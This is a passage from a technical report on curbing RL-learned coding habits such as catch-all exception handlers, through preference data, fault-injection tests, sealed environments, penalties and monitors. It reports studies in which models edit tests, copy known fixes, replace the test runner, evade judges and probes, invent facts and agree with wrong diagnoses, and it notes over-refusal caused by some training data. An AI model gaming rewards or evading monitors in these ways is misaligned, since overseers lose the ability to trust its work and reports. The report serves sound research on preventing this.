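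A result on a much newer model is more relevant here. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 devised further training for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint approached the released model's scores on ten problems, including reward hacking. This suggests that a few thousand examples can make a difference even in a large commercial model. But the benchmarks measure broad problems rather than how often a model shows a particular coding habit, and training examples are not necessarily human judgements.

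Some developers use far more data because they have broader aims. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 preference pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. It reports that human-written refusals, which were unlike the model's own text, made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, while refusals the model wrote itself after a suitable instruction did not. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly concludes that the quality of the preferred responses affects the result most, so two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in usefulness.

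The table sets these amounts beside two results on code from earlier in the report.

| Behaviour | Kind of data | Amount | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot movement | Human choices between clips | 700 | Nearly matched training on the true score | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflips | Human choices between clips | 900 | Robot performed them consistently | Christiano and colleagues |
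| General answer quality | Choices by a gold reward model | Under about 2,000 | Reward models barely beat chance | Gao and colleagues |
| General answer quality | Simulated choices collected during training | Under 20,000 | Matched 200,000 collected beforehand | Asghari and colleagues |
| Harmful answers after training on insecure code | Secure code to imitate | 140 (paper gives 120) | 0.1% of answers still misaligned | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
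| Ten alignment failures | Training examples | About 2,400 | Approached the released model's scores | Chen and colleagues |
| Code smells | Pairs chosen by analysis tools | 9,077 | Clean solutions rose from 82.1% to 84.9% with DPO, or 94.8% with imitation | Yin and colleagues |
| Security flaws in Python | Machine-written pairs | 9,987 | Flawed programs fell from 56.3% to 11.4% | Saqib and colleagues |

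The cases in the last two rows are the most similar to needless error handling. The 59,000 pairs for Target-DPO and the 125,528 conversations for Span-KTO were used for wider aims. None of these experiments started with a coding habit that a long RL run had strengthened, and none varied the number of human judgements to measure how this affected the habit rate.

### The missing experiment

A dose-response experiment would fill this gap. It would give copies of the same model different amounts of targeted data and measure how much of the habit remained in each:

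1. Take a checkpoint that has been through a long RL run on tests, and measure how often it writes needless catch-alls.
2. Collect targeted pairs from many software projects, and draw sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and so on up to 100,000, with each larger set containing the smaller ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of the checkpoint on each set with the same method and settings, and repeat each run several times to measure chance variation.
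4. Plot the habit rate and test success against the number of pairs, using tasks from held-out repositories, meaning projects that supplied no training pairs.

With 1,000 held-out tasks, the standard error of a habit rate near 5% would be about 0.7 percentage points. The tasks should include cases like the backup script, so that the researchers notice if the model no longer catches errors that it should catch.

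At five minutes each, 100,000 human judgements would take more than 8,000 hours. People could instead judge every pair in the smaller sets and use a model whose judgements they had checked to label the rest. Under DPO, training on closely matched pairs can also lower the probability that the model gives to good code, so the researchers would need to guard against this. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes training a Polish model on over 72,000 examples, recommends a variant called DPO-P for pairs that differ by only a few edits.

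Further runs could separate the three quantities. To test coverage, the researchers could draw 3,000 pairs from 10, 100 or 1,000 projects. To test pressure, they could keep the pairs the same and vary β. Runs on untargeted pairs would show whether targeting reduces the data needed by a factor of about twenty, and training a model only to imitate the preferred solutions would show whether the comparisons add anything.

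If catch-all exception handlers had been helping faulty programs pass tests, removing them could lower the test score without making the model any less skilled. A second set of tests that checks returned values, such as the price of an item, would distinguish faults the handlers had hidden from lost ability.

Finally, the researchers should resume RL with the original tests and see how quickly the habit returns. They should also repeat the experiment on more than one model family, because Khalifa and colleagues found that some families were much more prone to hacking than others after the same training.

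The existing evidence allows only a guess at how many pairs are needed. A few hundred matched pairs should be enough to establish what people prefer, but changing the habit across many kinds of project probably takes between 1,000 and 10,000 varied pairs, so the experiment should test more dataset sizes in that range than elsewhere. If extra pairs stopped lowering the habit rate while it was still well above zero, the runs that varied coverage and pressure would show which of the two was the limit.

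## Changing tasks and tests so that the habit stops paying

A habit removed with preference data may return if RL continues on tests that reward it. Developers can instead change the tasks and tests so that `get_price` with its catch-all no longer earns the full reward. This requires writing better tests and closing loopholes in the training environment, rather than comparing pairs of solutions.

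### A test in which the database fails

The online shop's tests never make the database fail, so a correct query never triggers the `except` line. A developer can add a test that does:

```python
def test_database_failure_reaches_caller():
    db = BrokenDatabase()  # every query raises ConnectionError
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        get_price(db, item_id=7)
```

In this technique, called fault injection, the tester causes a failure on purpose to see how the program responds. The test passes only if `get_price` raises an exception. Code without error handling passes because the `ConnectionError` reaches the calling code. The catch-all version fails because it returns 0. A version that catches the database error and raises a clearer one also passes, as it should.

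Not every task needs such a test. Take the invented pass rates from the earlier example, 50% for plain code and 53% for code with a catch-all, and suppose that a rollout earns the reward only if every test passes. If a share f of the tasks includes a fault-injection test, the catch-all fails on all of those and passes 0.53(1 − f) of the time overall. Plain code stays at 50%, provided that it passes the new test whenever it passes the others. The two are equal when:

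$$0.53\,(1-f) = 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{0.03}{0.53} \approx 0.057$$

Fault-injection tests on about 6% of tasks would cancel the advantage of using a catch-all. With tests on 10% of tasks, code with a catch-all would pass 47.7% of the time, and the reward would favour plain code. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which lowers the share of tasks needed to break even to about 5% when half of the rollouts use a catch-all.

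The break-even share depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, so it can be much higher. On the hard tasks in the earlier example, plain code passes 2% of the time and code with the catch-all passes 5%, so the break-even share is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. Developers rarely know these rates, so it is safer to add the test wherever a program can simulate a failure.

The all-or-nothing reward also matters. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, failing one test out of twenty would reduce it by only a twentieth.

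The tests also work better before the habit is established. Suppose that, on a task with the new test, 95% of rollouts already use a catch-all and plain code passes half the time. Only 18% of groups of eight rollouts would then contain a passing solution, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups because every rollout in them fails. A developer could reduce the habit with preference data first and then use the tests to keep it from returning.

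One such test is not enough, because a model could drop the `try` block and write `if row is None: return 0`. That code passes when the connection breaks but still returns a price of 0 for a missing item. A second test that requests a nonexistent item can catch this. Other tasks should reward catching errors, for example by giving the backup script one unreadable file and checking that it reports the file and copies the rest.

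### When the model can tell which tasks have the test

The 6% figure assumes that the model cannot recognise the tasks with fault-injection tests. If the request mentions connection errors only in those tasks, or their test folders contain a file called `broken_database.py`, the model could write plain code in them and keep the catch-all in the other 94%. It would pass 52.8% of the time, against 50% for a model that always wrote plain code, so training would reward spotting the tests. Most users' projects would lack these clues, so the model would still write the catch-all in them.

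Developers can make the tests harder to spot by hiding them from the agent and adding them to many kinds of task. But a hidden test of how code handles a database failure can be unfair if the request doesn't specify what should happen. One solution is to put the same general rule in every task, such as "let errors reach the calling code unless the task says otherwise". This makes the requirement clear without revealing which tasks test it.

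### More tests of the ordinary kind

A less specialised remedy is to test more inputs. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and its extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 machine-generated tests to each. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares the two sets of tests as rewards. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, using the original tests in five runs and only the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. The researcher preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before collecting the data.

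A lot of wrong code passed the original tests, and the training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with them than with the extra tests. A check before training had marked 77 problems as leaky. On those problems, 45.9% of rewarded solutions failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Yet training on the original tests did little measurable harm. On 292 held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin the researcher had set in advance. The difference also stayed within the margin for two other small models. In 800-step runs with those two models, the share of rewarded solutions that were wrong showed no growth, although a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed for one of them.

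This null result is good evidence that a leaky test suite does not always damage a model. It is weaker evidence about catch-alls, because the wrong solutions mostly contained bugs specific to one problem. In the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that the researcher confirmed as wrong were different. A model gains nothing by repeating such a bug on another problem, but the same error handling can help faulty attempts pass on thousands of tasks. The held-out tests also measured only correctness, not coding habits, and the models were small and the runs short.

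The same experiment suggests a way to find the problems that most need better tests. Before training, the researcher drew 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which problems would later have wrong code rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The researcher estimates that repairing the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions.

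However, extra tests also introduce errors. The researcher reviewed all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed them and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Others failed because a test rejected correct code, supplied an input the problem did not allow, or hit a time limit. A reward based on such tests penalises good solutions.

### Checking the tests on right and wrong code

Tests for larger software projects can also let incorrect fixes pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches (proposed code changes) that would pass the tests without fixing the reported bug, then ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same inputs. On 22.4% of the tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the real fix. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the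 share averaged 57.8% over three runs, so a test suite that is adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

These rates do not show how often a model cheats in training. Both models were told to find wrong patches and saw part of the real fix, and the tasks came from only two projects. Some of the differences appeared only on inputs that the bug report did not mention. For inputs that it did mention, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

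Rajan's study of actual training data is more informative. Other researchers had fine-tuned an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 rollouts selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the real fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different result from it on a case described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, but a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One removed security checks from a login service. Reviews by other models supported rates between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the verdicts. In a second training set, the rate was 5.4%. Rajan did not measure how these wrong fixes affected the models trained on them.

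Tests meant to block wrong patches are hard to write well. When Rajan had a model write such tests, 61.9% of them failed on the correct fix. Used as rewards, those tests would have penalised the code that the developer wanted. A model judge was a poor safeguard. Rajan was able to check 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong.

The remedy is to run every new test on both kinds of code. For `get_price`, the plain version must pass the fault-injection test and the catch-all version must fail it. With this check, Rajan obtained valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. The method requires a known correct solution, which tasks built from real bug fixes already have.

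People can also repair tests, but this takes time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. A single round of attacks on the repaired version still found wrong patches that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Rajan also cites the Arctic-SWE project, which strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains from training on the results. Better tests may therefore help more on large projects than they did on MBPP.

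### Hiding the tests and sealing the environment

Better tests achieve little if the agent can edit them or look up the answer. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to fix bugs in software projects using three different harnesses. While building the system, they identified six ways in which the reward could stop reflecting real success:

| Problem | Incidence before the defence | Defence |
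|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works, and restore it for grading |
| Agent downloads the known fix | 1.9% | Block the network with a firewall that the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| Grader applies the known fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |
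| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Package everything it needs with the task |
| Project is only partly built | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a score of zero |

The last three problems are faults in the environment, not shortcuts by the agent, but they also corrupt training. If the grader applies the known fix, every attempt passes, even one that changes nothing.

Du and colleagues don't report how often the problems occurred once the defences were in place, so the table shows how common the problems were but not how well the defences worked. With the defences, the model gained between 5.8 and 9.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. They did one main run per harness and none without the defences, so it is unclear how much the defences contributed to the gains.

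Withholding the tests until grading prevents the agent from editing them or copying their expected values into its code. But the agent also cannot run them to check its work, and the request has to describe the wanted behaviour more fully. Withholding tests does not by itself discourage catch-all handlers, because a handler that sometimes turns a crash into a pass earns extra reward whether or not the agent has seen the tests.

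Hiding a project's commit history prevents an agent from copying a fix from it. Du and colleagues hide all of it, although engineers often use old commits to learn why a line exists. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes removing only the commits made after the task's date, which preserves that information.

A firewall stops the agent from downloading the fix, but it also breaks tasks that install packages or contact an outside service. The Qwen team therefore blocks the network only where the task does not need it. Du and colleagues packaged the grader's tools with the task, which raised the median grading time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds.

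These measures reduce the reward for cheating more reliably than they stop the attempts. After the Qwen team cleaned its environments, 21.1% of Qwen-Turbo's rollouts still searched the project's history. Those rollouts passed 56.6% of the time, below the overall rate of 60.0%, so searching no longer appeared to help. Rollouts that looked for a fix outside the project passed slightly more often than average, at 61.7%. The team considers these measures "insufficient on their own" and added a monitor that reads the rollouts during training.

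Gui tested nine finished models on 20 hard tasks and found similar behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 was the clear exception. Its only flagged behaviour was inspecting the installed packages in a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary work in that setting. Two of the 20 tasks drew no attempts from any model.

When the project's history held nothing useful, some models searched the rest of the machine. A developer therefore has to clean temporary folders, installed packages and stored copies of the source as well as the project itself. In one run, a model tried several places, found nothing and then worked out the fix from the code. In training, a sealed environment would reward only that last step. But a fruitless search carries little penalty, so sealing the environment may not be enough to remove a search habit the model already has.

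### Removing tasks whose tests do not match the request

Some tests reward a bad habit because they require it. Suppose the request is for errors to reach the calling code, but an old test expects `get_price` to return 0 for a missing item. A solution that follows the request will fail that test, while one that catches every error and returns 0 will pass. Adding more tests would not help, so the developer has to correct the old test or drop the task.

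The Qwen team built a model judge to find such tasks. The judge is an agent that reads the project and its tests, runs commands, and decides whether the request is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. In the examples given in *The Verification Horizon*, some requests consisted of a few words or referred to a private discussion that the coding agent could not read. Some tests checked an unrelated feature or required the solution to reproduce a spelling mistake.

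The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that agreed with the human labels, and recall is the share of positive human labels that the judge found. Given worked examples and the correct fix, the judge had 100% precision and 83% recall on whether the request was clear, and 76% precision and 87% recall on whether the tests matched the request. The second question is harder because the judge has to determine what the tests check.

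A version of Qwen-Turbo trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than a version trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team published training curves but no exact gains. These benchmarks measure how many tasks a model solves, so they don't show whether filtering reduced any coding habit.

Filtering takes computing time and removes tasks. The best version of the judge needed 27 turns on average for each judgement, and the team combined three judgements per task. Losing the tasks may do little harm, because those that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A developer who took them for hard but fair problems would waste rollouts on them.

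### New tasks can bring new loopholes

Developers also need harder tasks as a model improves, and each new way of making them can give the model a new shortcut to the reward. To create training tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent take a working project with many tests and remove the code for one feature while keeping the rest working. The model then had to rebuild the feature, and its reward depended on the tests for that feature.

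Deleting the source code sometimes left information about it in other files that programming tools create, such as caches and compiled versions. In one case, the model recovered the definition of a deleted function from a leftover cache. In another, it reconstructed a third-party library's interface from compiled code. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools and does not say how often the model used such shortcuts.

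The leak in these tasks was in the surrounding files, so the tests themselves could be sound. A developer could prevent it by deleting all generated files and rebuilding the project from the remaining source before training starts. Fault-injection tests carry a similar risk. If a tool adds a fake database to the project and leaves its compiled file behind, the model has a clue that the task includes the test.

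### Easier problems leave less to gain

Developers can also weaken the incentive to cheat by choosing problems that the model can solve honestly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a study mainly about monitors. They trained the model on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. They made three datasets of equal size, on which the model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems before training.

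Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest dataset learned to hack, but only six of ten did on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest dataset. The difference in the number of runs that hacked has about a 9% probability of arising by chance, counting gaps that large in either direction. The evidence for the delay is stronger, with a reported probability below 0.1%. To check whether more hacking would appear later, the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes.

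The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains this. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 hacks the tests and passes. If three of the others pass honestly, the hack gets an advantage of about +1.7. If seven pass honestly, it gets only +1.0, because passing is more common in the group. A catch-all also gains less on easier tasks for this reason, and there are fewer faulty attempts that it can turn into passes.

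Easy problems are of limited use, since a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that another model solved one to three times in four attempts. This filter and their other checks reduced 36,884 candidates to 2,699. Training on 951 tasks in this range improved the model, while training on a random sample of 951 candidates did not. The selection also goes out of date as the model trains. In one harness, the share of tasks the model solved either every time or never rose from 44.7% to 51.4% during training, so a developer would need to keep replacing tasks.

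In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, most runs learned to hack even on the easiest dataset. They conclude that better monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design". Making the problems easier doesn't replace careful design either, because it leaves the loophole open.

### Habits that tests cannot reach

A test can discourage a habit only if the habit changes what the code does under that test. Hidden test cases expose special-casing, and running an intact copy of the tests exposes most tampering. But a known fix that the agent has copied is correct code, so it passes any fair test. Dealing with copying requires a sealed environment or a record of the agent's actions.

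Hiding errors is the easiest to test for among the habits that make working code worse. A developer can break the database connection, remove a file or send a malformed reply, and then check how the code responds. Each kind of failure needs its own test, but a program can generate many of these tests.

Tests mostly miss bloat and poor structure. Suppose the model adds twenty lines of comments to `get_price`, duplicates a function from elsewhere in the project, and checks for a field that every row has. The function still returns the same prices and raises the same errors as a three-line version without these additions, so both pass the same tests. A developer could expose the needless check by testing a row without the field, but the project never produces such a row, and the MBPP researcher classified that kind of test as faulty.

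Poor structure causes problems when someone has to change the code. A task could, in principle, detect some of these problems by asking the agent to add a second feature to its own earlier work, such as support for prices in several currencies. The agent should fail at this second step more often if its earlier code is badly organised. However, the signal would be weak because a capable model can often extend messy code. Each task would also take longer to run. A developer who wants to discourage bloat directly has to score the code itself as well as what it does.

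## Penalising the habit in the reward

When tests cannot catch a habit, a developer can lower the reward each time the habit appears. This requires a detector, and what the model learns depends largely on the detector's mistakes.

### Four ways to detect the habit

The detector that needs the least compute is a static-analysis rule, which examines source code without running it. Each issue it flags can reduce the model's reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) does this with Bandit, a tool that flags risky Python such as weak cryptography, so code with serious findings earns less even if it passes its tests. For `get_price`, a rule could flag any `except Exception` block that returns a constant. The rule always returns the same result for the same code, but it doesn't account for what the code is for. It also misses `prices.get(item_id, 0)`, which returns the same made-up price without an `except`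 line.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. A judging model receives the request, the code and the rubric, and scores the code on each criterion. A rubric can cover questions that a static rule cannot decide, such as whether any handler hides an error that should reach the calling code. But the judge's individual verdicts are unreliable. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team scored 671 web-design tasks with checklists that averaged 25.9 items. The judges' rankings of eight models correlated closely with human rankings (0.81 to 0.91), but the judges agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. RL compares individual rollouts on the same task, so the 34–41% agreement matters more here.

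A reward model trained on preference data scores a solution to a task with a single number. It may misjudge unfamiliar code, and because the score comes without a reason, the developer cannot easily tell which feature is being penalised. The Qwen team decided against training one on its engineers' reactions because it expected the reward model to be a fixed, simplified copy of what users want, and a stronger coding model to exploit the differences between the two. No published study appears to have trained a reward model on judgements of maintainability, used it in RL for code, and checked the result with independent measures.

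A monitor can read the whole rollout, including the commands, files opened, network requests and edits, and flag suspicious steps. It can catch an agent copying a known fix, even though the copying leaves no trace in the finished code. But it may miss a shortcut that nobody has described to it, or flag an engineer's normal use of the project's history. Simple rules can also be applied to rollouts. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based penalties for inefficient or abnormal behaviour that apply whether or not the task succeeds. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a penalty for agents that create to-do items and leave them unfinished.

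### The break-even penalty

A penalty works only if it costs the model more than the habit earns. Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and that plain code passes with probability p. The habit raises this probability by g. The detector flags a share d of rollouts with the habit (the detection rate) and a share a of rollouts without it (the false-alarm rate). Each flag costs λ. The expected rewards are:

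- with the habit: p + g − λd
- without it: p − λa

The habit stops paying when the second is larger:

$$\lambda > \frac{g}{d-a}$$

In the earlier invented example, a catch-all raises the pass rate by 0.03. If the detector catches 60% of catch-alls and wrongly flags 5% of plain code, the break-even penalty is 0.03/0.55, or about 0.055 of a passing reward. With a penalty of 0.10, code with a catch-all would earn 0.47 on average and plain code would earn 0.495.

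The formula assumes that the penalty also applies to failed rollouts. If only passing code can lose reward, as *SecureCodeRL* describes, the break-even penalty in this example rises to about 0.10. On the hard tasks, where plain code passes 2% of the time and code with a catch-all passes 5%, it rises to 1.03, so a flagged solution that passed would have to score less than one that failed.

GRPO complicates this calculation because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight versions of `get_price` pass and the detector flags four of them. The rewards differ only by the penalty of 0.055, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four versions had passed and four had failed. A penalty smaller than 0.055 may therefore be enough if many groups contain only passes or only failures. False alarms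 also become more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags one passing version out of eight, that version gets an advantage of −2.65.

To use the formula, a developer needs estimates of d and a, which take a little human judgement. Programmers could label 200 outputs as having the habit and 200 as not having it. If the detector flagged 60% of the first set and 5% of the second, the 95% interval for the break-even penalty would run from about 0.048 to 0.063.

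These estimates hold only while the model keeps writing the same kind of code, and the penalty pushes it towards code that the detector misses. Suppose the detector flags `except Exception: return 0` 60% of the time but `if row is None: return 0` only 10% of the time, and both raise the pass rate by 0.03. With a penalty of 0.10, the `except` version earns 0.025 less than plain code, while the `if` version earns 0.025 more. As training replaced the `except` version with the `if` version, the overall detection rate would fall from 60% towards 10%, and the break-even penalty would rise from 0.055 to 0.60. If detection fell to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, no penalty would be large enough to offset the gain in pass rate.

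### Monitors that lost accuracy during training

Wong and colleagues studied this problem in the environment described earlier, where Qwen3-4B could replace the function that ran the tests. The model earned a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and another 0.5 for code that compiled. They ran each condition ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the model almost stopped producing correct solutions.

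The experiments tested two realistic monitors. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which scored each response for signs of cheating without being told about the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it writes, trained on examples of deception from other datasets. A flagged response lost 3.0 in reward, as much as a correct solution earned.

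In most runs, the model still learned to hack. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels, so the monitors' mistakes had no pattern that a model could learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the judge and the probe, although the real monitors had been 86% and 76% accurate before training.

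The table applies the break-even formula to the detection and false-alarm rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training. The break-even figures are this report's calculations, not their results. The calculations use a gain from hacking of 0.65, which assumes that a hack always passes and that an honest attempt passes 35% of the time, the average when hacking took hold.

| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Break-even penalty (1 = reward for passing) |
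|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.79 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.02 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.04 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.57 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.63 |

The actual penalty was 1, which was too small for the probe from the start and about break-even for the Qwen3 235B judge. This explains part of the failure. But the table does not explain why the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy should do at least as well as that judge. The Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 judges also have almost the same break-even penalty, yet models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

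The real monitors got worse during training as the models learned to write hacks that the monitors did not flag, which Wong and colleagues call monitor evasion. In three of the runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges in the table were not used in those runs, but their accuracy on the same rollouts fell by 30–34%. A second judge is therefore not necessarily an independent check, though the researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy as the monitor than Qwen3 235B did. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

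The first hacks to get past the probe were ones it would have missed even before training. Later, the model's activations also changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment prevented hacking when the researchers repeated those runs, and suppressed it in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the activations shifted about as much as with the original probe. Training a separate probe for each run would probably cost too much in large-scale RL.

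In another environment, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of invented biographies in a prepared test set, with a false-alarm rate of 32%. It caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the habit spread during training. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the probe was no longer better than chance at detecting them.

### Stronger penalties and their side effects

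When detection falls, the obvious response is a larger penalty. Wong and colleagues tested penalties of half, one and two times the reward for passing, and varied how easily a monitor raised a flag. The small penalties did not prevent hacking. The models did not need to evade the monitor, because hacking still earned a net reward despite the occasional penalty.

The model hacked in fewer runs when the monitor contributed more to the reward (a correlation of −0.65). When the monitor was a probe, a larger contribution also went with a larger shift in the model's activations, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude). In the harshest setting, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers, because incorrect answers lowered the probe's score.

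The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalising them. Screening removes the reward for a detected hack but gives the model less information about the detector. With probes, it completely stopped the shift in activations, although some hacks the probe missed still spread. With judges, it brought no benefit. Screening also carries another risk. As described earlier, Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls when the company discarded examples that contained them.

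From these results, Wong and colleagues recommend that developers:

- choose judges whose errors are hard to predict and that stay accurate as the model changes, instead of relying on accuracy before training
- use larger judging models
- train probes on examples from the same environment where practical
- accept more false alarms in return for catching more hacks
- screen flagged rollouts when the detector is a probe

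They also recommend easier training problems, for the reasons given earlier. They tested combinations of these measures in the biography environment and in a medical one, where a model giving advice could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Compared with unmonitored training, the share of invented biographies fell by 86 percentage points with an improved judge but by only 9 points with an improved probe. In the medical environment, both kinds of monitor reduced wrongful agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

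The advice to accept false alarms works for test tampering, which is never right, but less well for error handling, where a false alarm may penalise a handler that the program needs. The evidence also comes from one small model that answered without reasoning first, in environments where researchers knew exactly what counted as a hack.

### A monitor that developers update during training

*The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen team's monitor, which is regularly updated. For each rollout, it records the commands, network requests, use of the project's history, files opened and edited, and the final patch. It then compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original pull request. Each entry describes the evidence to look for, what the agent could learn from the shortcut, and how to respond. A match brings a penalty on tokens in the rollout, which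 lowers the reward for using the shortcut.

The updates follow a cycle:

1. After a period of training, the team samples new rollouts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. An agent reviews them for shortcuts that are not yet on the list.
3. The team adds patterns that keep recurring.
4. RL continues with the updated monitor.

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three sets of software tasks. In the table, a clean solution passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a hacked solution passes but triggers it. The totals are the sums of the two.

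| Benchmark | Clean, without monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, without monitor | Hacked, with monitor | All passes, without monitor | All passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% | 77.84% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% | 74.49% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% | 54.04% | 50.40% |
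| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, hacked solutions fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who watched only that number would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The training curves help explain the gain in clean solutions. Without the monitor, their share dropped sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high, so the model was replacing clean solutions with hacked ones.

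The monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which solutions counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that was not on the list, its solutions would count as clean, and the figures would look the same as if hacking had stopped. The regular reviews make this less likely because they look for new patterns, but they also depend on a model noticing the shortcut. The 20-point rise in clean solutions may be genuine, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much of it is. The experiment also concerned shortcuts to an answer, not code quality.

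### How models raise a quality score without improving the code

A penalty for poor quality is open to the same problem. Developers often measure complexity by counting the decision points in each function. A function with nine `if` statements scores 10 on the usual scale. If the model splits it into three functions with three `if` statements each, every function scores 4. The program still makes the same decisions, but a reader has to follow them through three places. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor give an example of reward hacking in which a model learns to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric, but they do not report how often this happened.

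The Qwen team tried scoring web pages with judges that assessed screenshots against a rubric, with or without the source code. The model learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript (the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour) because this raised its score. A penalty meant to reduce bloat could increase it in the same way if the judge scores longer code as more careful.

The team then built a judge that uses the page. A planning model lists actions to try, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Software carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. A judging model then scores the recording and the source code against the rubric. When the team used these scores as the reward in RL, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with the judges that only looked. The team also used the judge to select the best of four answers for fine-tuning,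 which raised an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

For `get_price`, the equivalent would be a judge that disconnects the database and checks what the function returns. Longer code or a reassuring comment would not change a returned price of 0. But running the code doesn't show whether a colleague can read it, so a judge of readability still has to work from the text.

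Measurements outside RL point to the same weakness. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found only 70 that measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted. Kadam then compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. One technique had the model fix issues reported by a static analyser. It beat choosing the best of several attempts only on the analyser's own issue counts, and a judging model rated its code lower for all four models.

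### Adding a quality score to the test reward

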